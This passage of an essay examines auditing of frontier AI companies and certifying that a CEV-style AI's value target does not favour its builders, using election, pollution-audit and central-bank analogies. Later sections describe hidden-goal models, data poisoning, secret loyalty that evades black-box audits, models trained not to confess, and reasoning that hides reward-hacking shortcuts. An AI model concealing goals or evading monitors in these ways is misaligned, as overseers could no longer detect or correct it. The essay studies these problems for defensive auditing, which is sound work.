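| 4. Very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it would cheat given the chance | Evasion methods and technical weaknesses that nobody yet knows about |

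*Summary of the four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.*

Level 1 and level 2 audits are mainly good at finding mistakes and carelessness. Someone who suspects a company of lying should gain little confidence from a level 1 audit, since the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. Even a level 3 audit would not satisfy a very suspicious party when the stakes were very high. Level 4 draws on methods countries use to verify arms-control treaties, and might one day help the United States and China check each other's AI companies.

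Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1. One of their few examples is a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its AI might commit sabotage. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for leading AI companies and level 2 as an early goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest.

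The levels describe what auditors should be able to detect, but nobody has measured whether they do. A risk-limiting audit has a proven limit on the chance of confirming a wrong winner. In Gujarat, the repeat readings showed how many violations the auditors had passed. AI audits have no comparable figure, although researchers have begun to test auditors on models with planted hidden goals. Some of the plan's many contributors work for organizations that evaluate or certify AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and these organizations would get more work if companies adopted the plan.

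The plan is weakest on who pays auditors, because it requires the money to come from someone other than the audited company only from level 3 up. At lower levels, Brundage and colleagues rely mainly on disclosure of financial ties, limits on moving between jobs at auditors and AI companies, and a requirement that auditors not depend too heavily on one client. The results from Gujarat suggest requiring outside funding much sooner, because a level 1 auditor already has to take the company's word for a great deal, and a common fund needs no new technology. The plan does call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

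Random assignment would be harder to copy for AI audits, because only a few organizations can evaluate the most advanced models, and they have different specialties. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms that could do much the same job, and more volunteered than the experiment needed. A fund could still pay the AI evaluators, and someone other than the company could still choose among them.

### US law and proposals in late 2026

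The two main state laws on advanced AI do not require outside audits. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and disclose how much they used outside evaluators. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks, which makes a company's report somewhat more credible than a press release. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties. According to Brundage and colleagues, both laws fully cover information security but only partly cover misuse and unintended behavior, and they omit harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

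Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed going further in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a federal law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

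A month earlier, Politico had published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already in Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would not require evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

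If evaluators didn't need licenses, a company could hire an inexperienced or friendly one and still say it had passed an outside test. Arizona's senators did something similar when they hired Cyber Ninjas. But licenses don't make auditors honest. Gujarat's audit teams had to include people with degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and they still reported false numbers. Licensing is more useful if someone checks auditors' work and can revoke their licenses. Brundage and colleagues recommend both a program to accredit auditors and a separate body to audit them, modeled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies.

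Placing evaluators inside companies would partly solve the access problem but could make the evaluators less independent. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists' arguments that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more hopeful, since the same audit firms reported much more honestly when their incentives changed. But an evaluator who works in an AI company's office every day would probably feel more loyalty to it than a pollution auditor feels to a factory visited three times a year.

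### Secrecy, cost and capture

AI companies have good reason to fear that an auditor with full access to a model could expose a product worth billions, or help a hostile government steal it. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors and possible buyers under strict rules. Auditors could work on the company's premises, use computers that the company monitors, or each see only part of the material. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have helped test a system that hides the company's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the company, but so far only on small models that were not in public use.

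These precautions protect the company but do not help the public judge the audit. Outsiders would usually see a summary, and the full report would go to the company's board and perhaps a regulator. If auditors mostly read documents the company prepared for them, the audit could become one of the rituals that Power described. A summary is more credible if it states what the auditors asked to see, what the company refused, and who chose the samples. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do.

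Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues guess that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a company that spends billions on computing, though they could matter to a smaller rival. Audits would also take staff time, and a delay of 60 to 90 days could easily cost more than the auditors' fees. If audits are voluntary, only careful companies bear these costs.

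In Gujarat, competition among auditors pushed the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements. Paying auditors a fixed fee from a central fund prevents this, if whoever sets the fee knows what good work costs.

The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve quickly. New York's law suddenly created a market for bias auditors before anyone had agreed what a good bias audit was. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists in subjects such as biology and computer security, and that software could do some of the routine testing. Governments can also do part of the work. British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues still prefer private auditors under public supervision, because they doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up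 with the industry, and they don't want one institution to control all oversight of AI.

Private auditors can come to serve the companies they examine. Evaluators of AI models already depend on the companies' goodwill for access, and sometimes for money. A company may not invite back an evaluator that publishes a harsh report. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure even if the company still paid the evaluator.

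Critics also use "capture" to mean large companies shaping the law to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic does have an interest in rules that it can afford and smaller rivals cannot. That is a reason to examine the details of its proposals, especially who would choose the evaluators, but it does not show that outside testing is a bad idea. Legislators could exempt small developers and still require tests of the largest.

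AI audits may be easier to recheck than factory audits. A factory's emissions change from week to week, so a pollution auditor can always blame a different result on the weather or a new batch of dye. An AI company can store an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested, along with its settings. A second team, chosen and paid by someone else, could run a random sample of the same tests on that copy. The model's answers may vary a little between runs, but that would not easily explain a large difference.

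## What carries over to certifying an AI's value target

An AI built to follow coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is meant to do what humanity would want if it knew more. Outsiders would want to know whom such an AI would serve if it had the power to shape everyone's future, and in particular would want evidence that its value target does not favor its builders. Repeating an auditor's tests on a stored copy of the model does not reveal whom it would serve in that situation.

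A certificate has to separately rule out at least four ways dishonest builders could cheat. They could write a rule that gives their own wishes extra weight. They could write a fair rule but feed it false records of what people want. They could publish one program and run another. Or they could run the published program on accurate records, but train the AI inside it to predict that everyone would, on reflection, agree with the builders.

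| Claim | Closest existing model | Possible evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published rule treats people impartially | A central bank's published mandate | The text of the rule; a test of whether swapping two people's records changes the result | Extra weight for some trait that the builders share |
| The builders gathered the inputs honestly | Ballot custody; rival price indexes | Calls to randomly chosen people; comparison with lists that the builders do not control | Answers given under pressure |
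| The rule that ran is the published one | The code Georgia posts before an audit so that nobody can alter its tallies unnoticed | A similar code for the program; tamper-proof logs; cryptographic proof | Goals that the AI learned from its training data |
| The result follows from the rule | None that is close | Agreement among teams that built the procedure separately; trial predictions | Mistakes that all the teams share; predictions that nobody can check |

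*The four claims behind "this AI's value target does not favor its builders".*

All four claims have to be true. If each has a 1 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 4 percent, and a rival government with enough to lose might fight over a smaller chance than that. Excellent evidence for three claims can't make up for a guess about whether the result follows from the rule.

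### A rule that favors nobody

Outsiders can hold an AI's builders to a published rule, as they could hold New Zealand's central bank to its inflation target. Some favoritism is also easy to find in a written rule. One simple formal test of impartiality is to swap two people's records and see whether the result changes.

But a rule can pass that test and still favor the builders through something they have in common. When someone asked Yudkowsky whether the wishes of wiser people should count for more, he disliked the idea and replied that programmers who wrote their own definition of wisdom into the procedure would be "taking over the world by proxy". A rule that gave extra weight to anyone who understood AI would treat all names alike and still help AI companies. Auditors could catch this by adding up the builders' influence. If a company has 1,000 employees and the rule counts eight billion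 people equally, the employees should have one eight-millionth of the total.

Arbital describes a fallback rule that would be harder to judge. If the project's contributors rejected everyone's CEV, the AI would work out another version that left out any extrapolated person who, given unchecked power, would ignore everyone else's wishes. The rule names nobody, but its exclusions depend on predictions about how people would use power they have never had. Builders who controlled those predictions could use them to exclude their opponents.

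OpenAI and Anthropic already publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 2024, and Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Outsiders can read both, see what changes between versions, and test the public models against them, though neither document is a rule for combining everyone's wishes. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A tester could make the same request twice, once in Anthropic's name and once in a rival's, and compare the answers. The Model Spec includes sample exchanges with good and bad replies, which makes departures easier to spot.

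These documents are much weaker evidence for the other claims. A reader can't tell how closely the training followed the text, or whether the versions that employees use follow it at all. When Anthropic released the constitution, it said that some of its specialized models don't fully fit the document. Each company also writes and revises its own document, so it has the goal independence that New Zealand denied its central bank.

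### Calling people back

Suppose a project has recorded the views of 100 million people. An auditor picks 300 of them at random, contacts them again, and finds that every answer matches the project's record. If 1 percent or more of the records were wrong, the chance of picking 300 correct ones would be at most 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9 percent. The auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of the records are wrong. Comparison audits of ballots use the same arithmetic, and in both cases the total number of records hardly matters.

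An error rate of 1 percent in 100 million records still means a million false records. To rule out an error rate of 0.1 percent, the auditor must check about 3,000 people and find no mismatch, because at that rate the chance of finding none is about 5 percent (0.999^3,000). That is no more work than a large opinion poll, although almost 100,000 false records could remain.

In a real check, a single mismatch among the 300 would raise the limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. Some people will not answer, and dishonest builders could exploit this by inventing people. The auditor should therefore count everyone she can't reach as a mismatch, as election auditors can do with a ballot missing from its box. Then 15 unreachable people out of 300 would raise the limit to nearly 8 percent. If the response rate were as low as for Britain's Labour Force Survey, the check would be useless.

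An auditor who draws names only from the project's own records also can't find the people the project left out. She needs to draw a second sample from census lists or other sources that the builders don't control, and check whether those people are in the records. Even then, someone who fears her government may give the auditor the same false answer she gave the project.

Another problem is that CEV gives firm wishes more weight than weak ones. If forgers falsified 1 percent of the records and gave each ten times the normal strength, those records would carry about 9 percent of the total weight. The auditor can correct for this by drawing records in proportion to their weight.

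A CEV might also start from a model of each person's mind, which she couldn't check for accuracy the way she can check an interviewer's record of her answers. Yudkowsky imagined a detailed model, perhaps based on a complete readout of the brain, though he also wondered whether crude guesses from very little information might be enough.

### The program that ran

Builders could post a hash of their program, as Georgia does with its machine tallies, and cryptographic tools can already prove that a declared program produced a particular output. That would be enough to certify ordinary software, in which programmers write every instruction.

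An AI learns much of its behavior from data, so a proof that the right program ran does not show what the AI learned. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in models of various sizes. Random sampling works for ballots because changing the winner usually takes many false ones, but it is unlikely to catch so few documents in a large training set. If the set held a billion documents, an auditor who read 300 at random would have about one chance in 13,000 of seeing any of the 250.

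Banerjee and Aarne instead recommend filters that search for poisoned data, records of where the data came from, and tamper-proof logs of who did what. They consider all the current defenses badly underdeveloped. They worry mostly about spies, disloyal employees and other attackers whom the company would want to stop. If a CEV were rigged, the suspects would include the company's own leaders, who control the logs. Outsiders would need to receive copies of the logs during training, because the company could forge a log that it hands over afterwards.

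### Predicting what people would want

The calls to 300 or 3,000 people do not test the extrapolation, the step from what people want now to what they would want if they knew more. The extrapolation could be rigged even if every record were perfect. In an election, people can ignore the software and count the paper ballots, but an extrapolation has no equivalent record because nobody has written down what 100 million people would want after learning more.

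Yudkowsky knew that a process's name does not guarantee what the process does. He pointed out that someone could use the label "volition-extrapolating dynamic" for a process that imagines Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving of his leaves. Fred would object to that process, but he might not notice a subtler fault.

Some extrapolations are easier to check than others. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation short-distance if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it. She would accept a medium-distance one only after long education and argument, and a long-distance one would be incomprehensible to her as she is today. Auditors could therefore return to the people they had called, explain some short-distance extrapolations, and ask whether they agree. A persuasive AI might win agreement for false extrapolations too, so the auditors should secretly alter half of them.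 If people accept the altered ones just as often, their agreement is not evidence that the unaltered ones are correct.

Auditors could also ask the AI for predictions they can grade. The AI might predict, in a sealed file, how the views of 1,000 people on the treatment of farm animals will change after a month of study, and the auditors would then compare the prediction with the actual changes. This would give the extrapolation a small track record. But Yudkowsky's ideal includes what a person would think after fifty more years of growing up, and success over a month is weak evidence about fifty years.

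Yudkowsky opposes asking the AI to explain its conclusions to everyone. He guesses that even displaying its internal reasoning would hurt people, who should develop their own philosophies instead of asking a machine for the answer. Arbital adds that even looking inside the procedure could be dangerous, because the simulated future might contain ideas that could take over the mind of anyone who saw them. Even if these fears are justified, they create a serious problem for certification, because builders with something to hide could give the same reasons for secrecy.

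### No correct answer, no results and no second chance

After an election, everyone can agree that a true count exists, even if they disagree about what it is. There is no similar agreement that a true answer exists about what humanity would want if it "knew more." Two honest teams could each define that phrase in a defensible way and get different results.

Builders could exploit this by trying several procedures and keeping the one they liked best, which Yudkowsky calls gerrymandering. He would allow programmers about three tries if the first procedure failed, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and he warns against going through sixteen. Suppose that 5 percent of the defensible procedures favor the builders. The chance of finding at least one is 14 percent in three tries and 56 percent in sixteen. The builders would not have to falsify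 anything, and an auditor who examined only the final procedure would find it defensible. To detect the selection, she would need a complete record of the attempts, and the builders would have to announce each procedure before running it. According to Arbital, the version that passed after a dozen tries would probably be the first version "all of whose remaining flaws were hidden".

The public can at least compare inflation with a central bank's target every month. The effects of a CEV might take generations to appear, and a very powerful AI would influence how people judged them. The program the auditors examined might also be gone by then, because one of its first tasks is to replace itself with whatever procedure humanity would prefer. Auditors could inspect each replacement only if the AI were built to wait for them.

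Elections and central banks also leave room to correct mistakes. Voters can choose someone else next time, and a legislature can take back control of interest rates. Yudkowsky expects a moment when the builders set the AI irrevocably in motion. Until then, he thinks, they may switch it off but may not steer it. Nobody can build up a record like Colorado's for something that happens once. In Yudkowsky's design, the AI would still shut down or replace itself if humanity's extrapolated wishes turned against it. That safeguard helps if the builders made an honest mistake elsewhere, but it depends on the same extrapolation, which may never show that anyone objects if the builders have rigged it.

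### Dice

Yudkowsky proposed using chance to make choices that have no right answer. A program that uses random numbers needs a starting number, called a seed, and he joked that some seed might make you the ruler of Australia. He would roll thirteen six-sided dice to choose the seeds, then auction the dice on eBay. Thirteen dice can fall in about 13 billion ways, roughly three times the number of possible seeds of the length in his examples.

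Dice can show that nobody chose the seed, but only if the builders commit to the program first and then roll in front of their rivals, as election officials do. If they rolled in private, they could keep rolling until they liked the result. Dice also don't prevent a program from favoring its builders whatever the seed.

### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky also considered letting someone look at the outcome before it became irreversible. The programmers would appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would see the AI's predicted outcome and answer yes or no. The one-bit limit keeps the builders from learning what they would dislike about the future and adjusting the program until it suits them. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that no other information gets out.

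This protects the future from the builders' meddling, but it gives outsiders very little evidence, because they would not know what the judge saw or why she approved. If the builders chose her, they may have picked someone who would approve almost anything. Suppose she would approve 90 percent of fair outcomes and 45 percent of rigged ones. Her approval would then only double the odds that the outcome is fair.

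A Last Judge's no would also be hard to interpret. Yudkowsky worried about giving the past a veto over the future, and asked what Americans in 1800 would have thought of America in 2000. He suspected that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and that some might have doubted whether slavery should end if it led there. He thinks even a good future is guaranteed to contain something that would horrify people today. She would have to tell a shocking improvement from a disaster. Yudkowsky wrote that if he set himself ten such dilemmas, he would not get them all right.

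One way to reduce this problem is to ask the judge a narrower question, such as whether the builders, their investors and their families do unusually well in the predicted future. Someone from 1800 could have answered that about 2000 even if they disapproved of the marriages people had by then. But a judge who looked only for wealth and power would miss builders who wanted their religion or philosophy to prevail and expected no personal reward.

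People might also fight over who judges, because controlling a single judge who can stop the whole project is as tempting as controlling the starting procedure. Rival groups could each appoint a judge, but if any one judge could veto the result, a fair outcome would often fail. If ten judges each independently had a 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, all ten would approve only 11 percent of the time. If six votes were enough, a fair outcome would pass 97 percent of the time, but four groups could object and still lose. Drawing judges by lot, after letting every group strike some names from the list, would at least make it harder for any one group to control the judging.

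### Rival builders and rival auditors

Separate teams could build the procedure from the same published rule and compare their results. This is the closest equivalent to Cavallo's independent price index, and it should be better at detecting favoritism than error. Teams that learned from the same textbooks and used the same AI tools may share their mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy. But teams in Beijing and California would be unlikely to favor the same company by accident.

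The comparison needs well-chosen questions. If a rigged procedure gave different answers to 5 percent of questions, 60 random questions would probably expose it. If it differed on one question in 10,000, the teams would need about 30,000. A single question about who controls the AI could also matter more than all the others. The teams should finish and lock their procedures before anyone reveals the questions. A difference would not prove cheating, because the published rule might be vague.

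Auditors from rival groups could also examine one procedure together, much as Democrats and Republicans read Colorado's ballots, with each side watching for anything that helps the other. This arrangement is weaker when the rivals share something the rest of the world lacks. A panel from the three most powerful countries would probably catch favoritism toward one of them, but might approve a deal that favored all three. The panel would therefore need members from countries with no AI industry, and those members would need experts who do not work for the big powers, of whom there are few.

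### Searching for hidden goals

Rivest warned that hacked voting machines could behave differently when they detect a test. An AI may do the same, unlike ballots, which do not change when someone looks at them. Auditors of an AI therefore have to look for goals that the model does not show in ordinary tests, and researchers have begun to measure how often these auditors succeed.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases in the software that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. That team also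 could not look inside the model, so the exercise does not fully separate the value of having the data from the value of seeing inside the model.

One model and four teams are too few to give a success rate. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior and had an AI agent audit each one many times. With ordinary conversation, the agent identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of its attempts. The best tool, which had another AI write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0 percent. Tools for looking inside the model helped less. The results depended strongly on how the researchers trained the models. For the models whose training made the behavior hardest to identify, the average success rate was 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

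One hidden behavior was a small case of favoritism toward builders. The models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by talking with the models. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. With that tool, the agent found the favoritism in 29 of 32 attempts on two of the models.

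At these rates, an audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. If an auditor finds a hidden goal 58 percent of the time when there is one, and never reports one that isn't there, then finding nothing raises the odds that there is none by a factor of 1/0.42, or about 2.4. With a success rate of 22.2 percent, the factor is about 1.3. A completed risk-limiting audit with a 5 percent risk limit provides a factor of at least 20. The comparison is rough and may overstate how well the AI audits work, because the agent knew that each model had a planted behavior and could make ten guesses. But the agent ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger auditor might do better.

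In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), auditors who could only converse with models secretly loyal to one person found nothing unless they knew who that person was, and little even then. Checks of the training data did find planted examples. Outsiders who distrust a project at least know whom its AI might favor, but this result and the failure of Marks's fourth team are reasons to demand training data, which companies seldom show to anyone.

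Another approach is to train the model to confess its hidden objectives, using a method described in *Spilling the Beans* (2025). The company must let the auditor retrain a copy of the model, but she doesn't need the original training data or access to the model's internal workings. A detailed confession would give her something to investigate, but a denial would be weaker evidence, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that training models not to confess made confessions much rarer.

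### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors can check it for signs of a hidden goal. In October 2026, Google published evidence that a company can make this reasoning unreliable for that purpose, even by accident. The figures, from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, concern shortcuts, in which a model earns a good score in training without properly doing the task.

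In one small training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have seen an improvement. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

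This was a single run, and Google did not use it for any released model. But in a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

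The effect resembles what Nguyen warns about, experts inventing reasons for public use. An auditor can treat clean reasoning as good evidence only if nobody has trained the model to produce it. She would need to see the company's records of what it rewarded and penalized during training, and would need some way to check that they were complete.
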